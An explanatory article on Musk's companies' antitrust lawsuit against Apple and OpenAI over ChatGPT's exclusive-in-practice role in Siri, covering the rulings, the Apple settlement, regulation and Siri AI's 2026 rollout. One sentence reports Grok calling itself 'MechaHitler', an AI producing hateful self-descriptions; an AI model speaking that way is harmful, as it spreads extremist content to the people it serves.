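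X Corp. and xAI alleged in their *Complaint* (2025) that the deal "is exclusive", citing as support that Apple had integrated no other chatbot. Nobody disputes that, but it doesn't show that a contract required it. Musk's companies also alleged that xAI had asked Apple to integrate Grok without success, and that Anthropic had competed for the deal and lost. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had testified that Google couldn't reach an agreement because Apple had decided to integrate ChatGPT.

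Pichai's testimony is the most useful of these, but losing a contest to be Apple's first partner is different from being excluded by contract. Pichai also commented in 2025 on talks with Apple about adding Gemini to Siri, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal*. Those talks would have had little purpose if Apple had promised OpenAI to keep Gemini out indefinitely.

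Musk's companies don't necessarily need to find an exclusivity clause, because American courts can treat a deal as exclusive if it works that way in practice. But the plaintiff generally has to show that the deal shut rivals out of a substantial part of a market, which is difficult in this case.

### From a Siri request to two monopolies

X Corp. and xAI described Apple and OpenAI as two monopolists protecting each other. They put Apple's share of the American smartphone market at 65% and OpenAI's share of the chatbot market at 80% or more.

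When an iPhone owner asks Siri to plan a week of dinners, Siri can pass the request to ChatGPT but not to Grok, even if the owner prefers Grok. OpenAI therefore receives a request that its competitors had no chance to get. It can use these requests to improve ChatGPT, and a better ChatGPT attracts more users, who send more requests. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had testified that "the more people use" it, the more OpenAI could improve it. Competitors with fewer requests improve more slowly and find it harder to raise money. Some iPhone owners would also never download a competing app, because they already had a chatbot in Siri.

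Musk's companies also took the price as evidence. OpenAI normally charges for integrations because every answer uses computing power, but it gave ChatGPT to Apple for free. They concluded that OpenAI was giving up short-term profit to get prompts that its competitors couldn't get. But OpenAI also hoped to sell subscriptions to iPhone owners, which gave it another reason to accept these terms.

The training argument is also flawed, because Apple's privacy terms kept OpenAI from training on requests from people without a linked account. Those requests might make people more familiar with ChatGPT, but they wouldn't improve its models.

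Apple's alleged motive was to protect the iPhone from "super apps", which combine messaging, payments, shopping and other services. Musk wants to turn X into one, with Grok built in. People who did nearly everything in such an app might care less about which phone they owned and buy a cheaper one. Musk's companies quoted a document in which Apple worried about a market where "all that matters is who has the cheapest hardware". They argued that Apple made such a market less likely by holding Grok back.

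This part of the theory is much weaker. If Apple feared that AI would make phones interchangeable, it was strange to help the company with the most popular chatbot. OpenAI could build a super app too, and it later began developing its own devices. The plaintiffs answered that Apple would share in OpenAI's monopoly profits, but Apple could have collected a share from several chatbots. The plaintiffs themselves argued that Apple had sacrificed revenue by choosing only one.

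The complaint also covered the App Store. On 24 August 2025, X was the top free news app and Grok was second among free productivity apps, but neither appeared in Apple's "Must-Have Apps" section. ChatGPT did, and so did Dropbox, which ranked 24th for productivity. Musk's companies also accused Apple of delaying Grok's updates. Apple replied that its staff had explained why Grok was missing from certain lists and had suggested improvements to the app. It added that a list of editors' picks would be useless if it just repeated the download charts.

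### Where the 55% came from

X Corp. and xAI argued that the deal affected a large part of the chatbot market. Based on an estimate that Siri received 1.5 billion requests a day worldwide in 2024, they wrote that the deal gave OpenAI exclusive access to "up to 55 percent" of all potential chatbot prompts.

According to *OpenAI mocks Musk’s math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration*, OpenAI worked out that Musk's companies had apparently divided 1.5 billion by 2.7 billion, which does give about 55.6%. OpenAI took the 2.7 billion to be the total number of chatbot prompts a day. That can't be quite right, because Musk's companies also wrote that Siri's 1.5 billion requests exceeded all chatbot prompts in 2024. They more likely added Siri's requests to about 1.2 billion chatbot prompts and calculated Siri's share of the total.

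Either way, the estimate counts every Siri request as one ChatGPT might answer, including "Set a timer for ten minutes". It also includes requests from older iPhones that can't use the ChatGPT integration and from people who never switched it on. Of the remaining requests, OpenAI could train only on those from people who had linked an account. OpenAI called the relevant number "an unknown, unpleaded fraction of a fraction of a fraction" of 1.5 billion.

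The real fractions aren't public, but made-up ones show how quickly the number shrinks. If a fifth of Siri requests came from devices with ChatGPT switched on, and Siri handed off a tenth of those, ChatGPT would receive 30 million requests a day. If half of these came from linked accounts, OpenAI could train on 15 million, equal to a little over 1% of the 1.2 billion other chatbot prompts.

Musk's companies could fairly respond that, to judge competition, OpenAI should count the requests other chatbots could have won. People might have used Siri's chatbot feature more if they could have picked a chatbot they liked. This could raise the share above 1%, but nowhere near 55%, because the total would still include requests to set timers and requests from old iPhones.

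OpenAI also complained that the estimate used 2024 figures for a market that Musk's own companies described as growing exponentially. If chatbot use had doubled by the time of the lawsuit while Siri's traffic stayed the same, even the original method would give about 38%.

### "Choosing one partner first"

Apple and OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case in the autumn of 2025. Apple argued that its agreement wasn't exclusive and that Musk's companies hadn't alleged a term barring Apple from working with other chatbots. It told the court that "choosing one partner first is not unlawful," as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now*. Apple also said it was "widely known" that it intended to add other chatbots, and Craig Federighi had said so on the day of the 2024 announcement.

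Apple then argued that, even if no contract prevented it from doing so, antitrust law didn't require it to integrate every chatbot "regardless of quality, privacy or safety considerations". By the plaintiffs' logic, it added, X might have to offer ChatGPT on its own social network. Apple's argument is strong because companies in the United States can usually choose whom they do business with. It is weaker if Apple agreed with OpenAI to exclude other chatbots, because antitrust law treats an agreement between two companies differently from one company's decision about its own product.

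Apple also cited cost and safety in its defence. Musk's companies had described building Grok into X as a "major undertaking" that needed substantial investment, and Apple argued that integrating every chatbot into Siri would therefore take enormous resources. It also said it had to vet partners because of concerns such as child safety and non-consensual intimate images. OpenAI brought up the episode in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". But these objections to Grok don't explain why Gemini and Claude were also missing from Siri.

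Apple was most persuasive on the smartphone theory, which it broke into eight steps. For the theory to hold, opening Siri would have to lead people to send more prompts to Grok instead of other chatbots, and those prompts would have to make Grok much better. The X app would then have to become more popular and grow into a super app that people used in place of many phone features. Phone makers would have to sell simpler phones, and iPhone owners would have to buy them. Apple thought such super apps were at least a decade away, if they were possible at all.

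The chatbot claim depends on only the first two steps, and even those are doubtful. Grok had at most a few percent of the chatbot market. If it had won 3% of the 30 million daily handoffs in the invented example above, it would have gained 900,000 prompts a day, which would help a small chatbot but hardly threaten ChatGPT.

### The judge lets the case continue

Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the lawsuit on 13 November 2025, a limited victory for Musk. At this stage a judge considers whether a plaintiff's allegations, if true, could support a legal claim, and Pittman wrote that his order was not a judgment on the merits. He didn't explain his decision and asked the companies for further filings, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025).

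Pittman let the case go on but thought the issues were "more well-suited" to summary judgment, as quoted in iClarified's *Judge Allows Elon Musk's Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple and OpenAI to Proceed* (2025). In summary judgment, a judge decides a claim without a trial because the evidence leaves no important fact in dispute.

The judge had already kept the case in Fort Worth, telling the companies that they should move their headquarters there if they liked the local courts so much, according to Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*. He originally scheduled the trial for the four weeks beginning 19 October 2026, according to MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements set for Oct 2026* (2025).

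The companies then fought over documents. In January 2026 the court refused to make OpenAI hand over its source code. In May Magistrate Judge Hal Ray gave Musk's companies access to Federighi's relevant files but not to Tim Cook's, because the companies hadn't shown that Cook had unique evidence. OpenAI won access to relevant messages in Musk's Tesla and SpaceX accounts.

Ray's decision (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Order*, 2026) also bears directly on exclusivity. OpenAI was using Apple's agreement with Google in its defence, so Musk's companies asked for documents about how that agreement came about. Ray found the request too broad but ordered Apple to produce, by 17 June, related documents that mentioned possible exclusivity clauses for its AI providers. The order doesn't establish that any such clause existed, and its phrase "exclusive arrangement" is a quotation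 from the complaint.

Ray also refused to make Apple hand over general information about competition between smartphones. He wrote that the antitrust case was about the integration of OpenAI's software into Apple Intelligence. The ruling was only about documents, but it probably discouraged anyone who hoped to prove the super-app theory.

### Does opening Siri help Apple or Musk?

Bloomberg's March 2026 report came during this dispute over evidence. If Apple planned to let Gemini and Claude into Siri that autumn, it presumably believed that OpenAI had no right to stop it. The plan supports Apple's claim that the contract left it free to add other chatbots, at least by 2026.

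It doesn't rule out an earlier promise that had since expired. Two years of exclusivity from June 2024, for example, would have ended just before iOS 27 came out. But OpenAI reportedly asked for exactly that and Apple refused. OpenAI has an interest in this account, though lying about it would be risky because Musk's lawyers have presumably seen the contract. The account and Federighi's 2024 remarks together make a binding promise look unlikely.

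Apple's agreement with Google shows that Apple could buy AI technology from one of OpenAI's competitors, but it does not prove that ChatGPT's place was non-exclusive. Google supplied technology for Siri's underlying model, and a contract could allow that while still reserving the role of outside assistant for ChatGPT.

Musk's companies had prepared for the possibility that Apple would open Siri later. They wrote in the complaint that there was "no telling how long this exclusive arrangement will last" and that it harmed them "every moment" it lasted. They noted that OpenAI itself had complained that a six-month pause in its work would let competitors catch up. ChatGPT had been the only chatbot in Siri for more than 15 months when Bloomberg published its report, and that would reach about 21 months by the planned autumn release.

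Opening Siri wouldn't end a claim for past damages, though it would reduce the need for a court order covering future conduct. It would also support the argument by Musk's companies that Apple had no technical reason to limit Siri to one chatbot. Apple could answer that Extensions required a new system in which developers did much of the work, and that it couldn't have built this in time for iOS 18. Apple had announced its intention to open Siri more than a year before the lawsuit, which would count against any argument that it changed course only because Musk's companies sued.

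The length of the arrangement matters less than how much business it kept from competitors. Being shut out of a popular feature for six months could do more damage than being shut out of a neglected one for 21 months. By OpenAI's account, the integration was neglected and ChatGPT was losing market share anyway. Musk's companies could argue that this share might have fallen faster if Siri had been open, but the difference was probably small if few people used ChatGPT through Siri.

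On the public evidence, ChatGPT was exclusive in practice but probably not by contract, and the harm to Grok looks minor. The contract and OpenAI's usage figures, neither of which is public, could change this conclusion.

### Apple settles and OpenAI stays

On 14 September 2026, X Corp. and SpaceXAI asked the court to dismiss their claims against Apple but continued their case against OpenAI. They gave no reason in the filing and didn't say whether they had settled with Apple, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026).

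Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026) reported that the deal ended the legal battle between Musk and Apple. But by 16 September the judge had demanded an explanation, according to AppleInsider's *Musk doesn't get to just walk away from his Apple lawsuit* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* reports that OpenAI had filed an emergency motion on 15 September to see the terms, which it said might undermine the claims it still faced.

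OpenAI had good reason to be curious. If Apple had promised to include Grok in Siri, for example, OpenAI could have argued that Apple had always been free to make such a deal. OpenAI would also have wanted to know about any promise by Apple to help Musk's companies with evidence.

The judge ordered Apple and SpaceXAI to give him a copy of their settlement to read privately (Law360, *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*). He then ruled that OpenAI couldn't see it, because it wasn't relevant to the case against OpenAI (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). AppleInsider reported the ruling on 18 September 2026 (*OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI*).

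The ruling is a small reason to doubt that the settlement reveals much about ChatGPT's place in Siri. It doesn't disclose whether Apple paid anything or offered Grok anything, and the settlement doesn't establish who was right. Apple may have wanted to avoid a trial, and Musk's companies may have decided that the smartphone claims weren't worth pursuing.

As of late November, the remaining case was due to go before a jury in Fort Worth in March 2027, five months later than first planned, according to 凤凰网. Gary Bornstein, who also leads Epic Games' App Store case against Apple, will be OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, and John Hughes will lead for Musk's companies. The trial will be Musk's second against OpenAI in less than a year. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, rejected a separate claim that OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission to benefit humanity, but that verdict has no direct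 bearing on the Siri deal.

With Apple out of the lawsuit, Musk's companies can hardly use it to force Grok into Siri. They can still seek damages from OpenAI, and the trial may make the contract or the usage figures public.

### Rules in Europe and Japan

Musk's companies have to persuade a Texas jury that the Siri deal harmed competition. In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) could open an assistant to rivals without such a trial. The European Commission designates important services run by very large technology companies, and those services must then meet openness requirements. The Commission doesn't first have to prove that a particular deal hurt a particular competitor.

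Virtual assistants are among the ten types of service the DMA covers, but the Commission had not designated one by 14 September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*). Siri therefore had no duties of its own under the law when Apple was finishing iOS 27.

European commercial broadcasters had asked the Commission in March 2026 to designate smart TV systems and assistants, including Siri. They wanted it to use a qualitative assessment, which lets it designate an important service that falls below the law's usual user thresholds. The Commission had already done this with iPadOS. The broadcasters were presumably more interested in how viewers find programmes than in Siri's access to rival chatbots, but designation could also have helped chatbot companies.

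On 28 April the Commission published its first review of the DMA. Constantin reports that it called the law "well-suited" to the rise of AI, saw no need to amend it and declined to add AI as a new category. The Commission could still designate Siri under the existing category without changing the law, but it had not done so.

The DMA does apply to iOS, and it requires Apple to give other companies' services access to iPhone features that Apple's own services use. A chatbot company might use this rule to ask for some of Siri's access to the phone. That would make the company's app more useful, but it wouldn't give the company a right to appear inside Siri.

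Japan's smartphone competition law, which came fully into force in December 2025, had a more visible effect. With iOS 26.2, Apple began letting people in Japan set the iPhone's side button to open another company's voice assistant instead of Siri. This goes further than Extensions in one way, because Siri never receives the request. But the button only opens the other company's app, so ChatGPT was still the only outside assistant that Siri could use.

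## What Apple showed and shipped, June to December 2026

No law required Apple to let Claude or Gemini into Siri in 2026, so the plan Bloomberg reported in March depended on Apple's choice. Apple had an obvious chance to announce it at its annual developer conference, which opened on 8 June. It presented a rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, and a separate Siri app, but didn't mention any other company's chatbot, not even ChatGPT, in the two press releases that introduced them.

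### The June announcement

Siri AI was meant to do what Apple first promised in 2024. In Apple's examples, it finds a restaurant a friend recommended in a message, or a hotel confirmation number in an old email. If a text about a potluck is on the screen, the user can ask Siri what to bring and then have it add a recipe to the Notes app.

Siri AI can also search the web to answer questions about "virtually any topic", such as when to see the next solar eclipse, and take follow-up questions. This was bad news for OpenAI, because in 2024 Apple had given Siri the questions about the user's own life and ChatGPT the ones that needed broad knowledge of the world. Siri AI was now supposed to handle both.

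Bloomberg's Mark Gurman had been right about much of the new Siri. The app saves past conversations and syncs them across the user's devices, and Siri can write or edit text almost anywhere people type. Apple announced the features in the March report that made Siri a stronger competitor to other chatbots, but did not announce the plan to open Siri to more of them.

iOS 27 runs on phones as old as the iPhone 11, but Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro model or newer. Apple planned to release Siri AI later in the year as a beta (software still in testing), in English first. In the European Union, it would work on the Mac and the Vision Pro headset but not, at first, on the iPhone or iPad. In a headline dated 9 June, Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act for that delay. Siri AI would also be delayed in China while Apple dealt with regulators.

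Apple also set daily limits on some features, including image generation, because they rely on powerful server models, according to Apple's *WWDC26* (2026). People with most iCloud+ plans, Apple's paid storage subscriptions, would have higher limits. Apple could therefore charge customers for heavier use of its own models, in addition to taking a share of what they pay OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Why was Extensions missing?

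Two days after the keynote, Pritchard asked in Tom's Guide what had happened to Extensions, in an article that called the conference "Apple's AI renaissance". Apple doesn't appear to have answered publicly.

On 14 June, iClarified's *Apple Has Built a Framework for Third-Party AI Models in Siri* (2026) relayed a report that iOS 27 already contained an internal framework for choosing between Siri, ChatGPT, Gemini and other models. iTech Post's *Apple Siri AI Model Choices Could Arrive With iOS 27 Release* (2026), published the same day, said the choice could arrive with iOS 27 itself. If these reports were right about the framework, Apple had the basic system three months before the release, which weakens the natural explanation that the software was unfinished.

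Even with the framework, AI companies would have had to update their own apps, and Apple normally gives developers the tools for such work at the June conference. Google and Anthropic might have managed without a public announcement, since Apple was reportedly testing the system with both, but other chatbot makers had no official way to start. The omission therefore made a broad opening in September unlikely, whatever Apple had running internally.

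Apple's quarrel with OpenAI is another possible reason for the omission, though not a very convincing one. Apple didn't file its trade-secret suit until 10 July, so the suit can't explain what was missing from the June keynote. OpenAI had been considering legal action since May, but if anything that dispute gave Apple a reason to let OpenAI's competitors in sooner.

Caution seems likelier, since Apple had already embarrassed itself once by showing Siri features it couldn't deliver. It may also have wanted people to get used to Siri AI before it gave them easy access to Claude and Gemini. Apple hasn't confirmed either explanation.

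### ChatGPT in the new Siri app

ChatGPT kept its place in Siri. *Siri AI app on iOS 27 lets users easily switch* (Mendes, 24 June 2026) describes how to choose it in the beta version of the Siri app. The user holds a finger on the text field, taps "Ask…" and picks Siri or ChatGPT. *I tried using ChatGPT inside the new Siri AI app* (Biswas), from the same beta period, reports that the field's label then changes from "Ask Siri" to "Ask ChatGPT". On a Mac, the user control-clicks the field instead.

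Biswas preferred this to the old arrangement, in which ChatGPT was "Siri's backup plan", because users could now decide for themselves when they wanted it. The menu also made ChatGPT easier to find. OpenAI had partly blamed the low use of the original integration on the fact that Apple shipped it switched off, but Mendes found that ChatGPT appeared in the new menu even when the extension was off in Settings. (Biswas still advised readers who couldn't find ChatGPT there to check the switch.)

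However, Siri and ChatGPT didn't have access to each other's part of the conversation. If someone asked Siri for the address of their hotel, then switched to ChatGPT and asked where to eat nearby, ChatGPT couldn't identify the hotel. This was inconvenient, but it also kept whatever Siri had found in the user's email from reaching OpenAI.

The app also switched back to Siri whenever Biswas started a new conversation, left one and came back, or closed the app, and no setting made ChatGPT the default. Mendes saw the same thing after closing the app and couldn't tell whether it was a bug. When Biswas asked ChatGPT, "Is it the Siri app?", Siri took over the conversation. Asking Siri to "Switch to ChatGPT" opened the separate ChatGPT app.

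Biswas signed in to a ChatGPT account, but the questions didn't show up in its history either. OpenAI says connecting an account lets users save requests there, so this may have been a fault in the test version. Biswas thought ChatGPT in Siri was convenient for quick questions but would still open the ChatGPT app for serious work. OpenAI's studies had found that most people did much the same.

The most important change for OpenAI, though less visible, was that Siri AI users must ask for ChatGPT before anything goes to OpenAI. The older Siri can offer ChatGPT unprompted. Apple also notes in its iOS 27 *iPhone User Guide* that the option to stop Siri from suggesting ChatGPT isn't available with Siri AI, presumably because Siri AI doesn't suggest it.

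Someone who asked the old Siri to plan a five-course meal might end up using ChatGPT without having thought of it. Siri AI will probably answer the request itself. OpenAI had complained in May that people had to name ChatGPT to get an answer from it. That was an exaggeration at the time, but it became nearly true for people who moved to Siri AI, because they must either name ChatGPT or pick it from the menu.

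ChatGPT also seems to have a smaller role in the camera than before. OpenAI's instructions for sending ChatGPT a picture through visual intelligence apply to iPhones without Siri AI. For iPhones with Siri AI, OpenAI refers users to Apple's instructions for the new Siri mode in the Camera app.

### The September code findings

On 13 September, the day before iOS 27 came out, a developer known as pdfu posted demonstrations of Claude and an OpenAI model working with Siri in ways Apple hadn't made available. The demonstrations relied on two system interfaces that Apple hasn't opened to outside developers. AppleInsider reported the next day that the test versions of iOS 27 and macOS 27 Golden Gate contained substantial references to letting users replace Siri AI.

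One interface, Model Delegation, is part of App Intents and lets Siri pass a request to another company's assistant. The other, Inference Providing, lets another company's model replace the Apple server model that plans Siri's actions, while Siri keeps its own appearance and voice.

When someone tells Siri AI, "Remind me to call the dentist at nine," one of Apple's models normally interprets the request. Software that Apple calls the system orchestrator connects Siri with functions on the device, including an index for searching the user's content and a toolbox of app actions. Siri can then create the reminder without involving another AI company.

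With Model Delegation, the user first chooses the assistant. TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri* (2026) describes how pdfu opened the "Search or Ask" bar on a Mac, selected Claude from the "Ask" menu and asked for a reminder. Claude interpreted the request and passed it back to Siri, which created the reminder because the task involved one of the system's own apps.

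Anthropic would therefore learn that the user wants to call the dentist at nine. Judging by the demonstration, Claude wouldn't need to see the user's other reminders. It could misunderstand the request and give Siri the wrong time, but Siri would control the Reminders app. Claude did some jobs by itself, such as making a CSV file (a simple spreadsheet), which Siri AI couldn't do.

With Inference Providing, the user asks Siri for the reminder and doesn't have to name another company. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Siri-Unterbau*, an article on the German Apple site ifun, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 replaced Apple's server model in pdfu's demonstration. GPT-5.6 received Siri's planner prompt (Apple's instructions for deciding what to do) and definitions of the tools it could use. To set the reminder, it would pick the right tool and fill in the task and time. Siri's software would carry out the action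 and return the result to the model, and Siri would then show or speak the answer.

OpenAI could learn far more this way, because the results sent back to the model can include personal data. For a reminder, the result might be little more than a confirmation, but to answer "When is Mom's flight landing?", the model might need the contents of an email with her flight details. OpenAI could also receive any request that would normally go to Apple's server model, not just those the user had chosen to share. The outside model would select the actions and their order, although Siri's software would still perform them.

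This would be hard to reconcile with Apple's privacy promises about Private Cloud Compute, which Apple couldn't keep if the requests went to OpenAI's ordinary servers. Apple might avoid this by running the outside model on servers it controls, an arrangement it had discussed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025.

The demonstrations are good evidence that Apple had built much of what Bloomberg described, but not that it had agreed to release it. Model Delegation closely matches the March plan, since Claude appears as a choice in Siri and the user decides when to consult it. A skilled developer got the interfaces working, but an ordinary iPhone owner couldn't use them, and Anthropic couldn't build a feature on them for its App Store app.

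Inference Providing is weaker evidence of what users will get. Apple's engineers compared several companies' models in 2025, so they would want an easy way to replace one model with another even if customers could never choose between them. Siri AI may well be "built to be replaceable", as AppleInsider's headline put it, with Apple rather than users choosing the replacement.

The EU's Digital Markets Act did not require Apple to offer a choice of models in Siri at the time, but TechSpot believed it did and so thought Apple would eventually have to open Siri officially.

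### The release and the reviews

Apple released iOS 27 and Siri AI on 14 September 2026, according to Apple's newsroom headlines. The next day, Nicolas reported that ChatGPT was still the only outside choice in the Mac's "Ask…" menu.

With Siri AI, Apple was finally delivering the conversational assistant it had promised in 2024. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026), published the day after the keynote and before the release, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already moved beyond chatbots to agents that could write code, use apps and handle tasks at work.

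Viticci (2026) was more enthusiastic in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy* in July, after using iOS 27 for a month. He called Siri AI "a much better Siri", expected it to be a massive success, and thought its new chatbot abilities would pose "a serious threat to OpenAI". His opinion of how well Siri AI worked deserves more weight than Axios', because he had used it, while Axios was reacting to a presentation. But he was using a test version and could only predict its success.

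Both judgements can be right. A free assistant already on the phone may be good enough for someone who wants a restaurant suggestion or a politer email, while someone who pays for Claude to write code has little reason to switch to Siri. If Viticci is right, Siri AI could draw more everyday questions away from ChatGPT than adding Claude and Gemini to a menu would.

Siri AI still had gaps after its release. On 8 November, AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) reported that Apple was exploring ways to make Siri more useful so it could keep up with rival AI apps. Some of the new abilities were already in test software, but others were months away.

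### Autumn updates and the position in December

Apple updated Siri AI quickly, but the updates did not add rival chatbots. Two days after the September release, Apple gave developers a test version of iOS 27.2 that supported Siri AI in more languages (Christoffel, 2026, *iOS 27.2 expands Siri AI to these new languages*). The finished update came out on 26 October with more Siri AI tools (Washenko, 2026, *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates*).

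By 3 November, Apple had let developers connect their apps' functions to Siri AI through custom actions and multi-step skills. Developers could test these internally at once but couldn't submit them to the App Store until the spring. Headlines that day could easily give the mistaken impression that Apple had carried out the March plan, including *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta* (Hardy, 2026) and *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026).

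Siri AI began to draw on other companies' apps in July. Testers of an early version got it to report how much charge their electric cars had left, according to *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* (Lovejoy, 2026). The car maker's app supplies that fact, while Siri interprets the question and answers it. A chatbot company wants its own model to do both. Anthropic might be able to offer an action that sends a question to Claude, but that wouldn't put Claude beside ChatGPT in Siri's menu.

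iOS 27.3 was in its third test version at the start of December, and Apple was expected to release it that month. MacDailyNews' *What’s new in Apple’s third betas of iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3* (2026), published on 1 December, lists many new things Siri AI can do in Apple's own apps, such as unsubscribing from mailing lists, managing Safari tabs, organising files and scheduling messages. The update also gives people with iCloud+ plans of 200GB or more higher daily limits on Apple Intelligence features that run on servers. The list contains no new outside assistant.

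One of the fixes concerned information that an app marks as locked. Siri AI now requires Face ID, Touch ID or a passcode before displaying it, which it hadn't done properly in the previous test version. Apple was still working out how its own assistant should handle other apps' private data, and adding several companies' chatbots would make that harder.

As of early December 2026, ChatGPT still appears to be the only outside assistant in Siri. It was the only extension named in the October version of Apple's iPhone guide, and Apple's *Turn on ChatGPT on Mac* describes the same controls for macOS 27. No Apple newsroom headline from 9 September to 13 November announced another. This conclusion relies on Apple not mentioning other assistants, but adding Claude or Gemini to Siri would have been major news, and Apple would have had to tell people how to turn them on.

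| What Bloomberg reported in March and May | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A Siri app that keeps past conversations | Released on 14 September |
| An Extensions page in Settings | Released, with ChatGPT as the only extension in Apple's guides |
| Claude, Gemini and other App Store chatbots in Siri | No sign of a release |
| A choice of rival models for writing and images | No sign of a release |

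Apple doesn't appear to have announced a date for adding other chatbots or publicly cancelled the plan. In March, Tom's Guide suggested that Extensions could arrive as late as spring 2027. Apple also intends to start accepting apps that use the new Siri AI actions that spring, but it hasn't linked the two.
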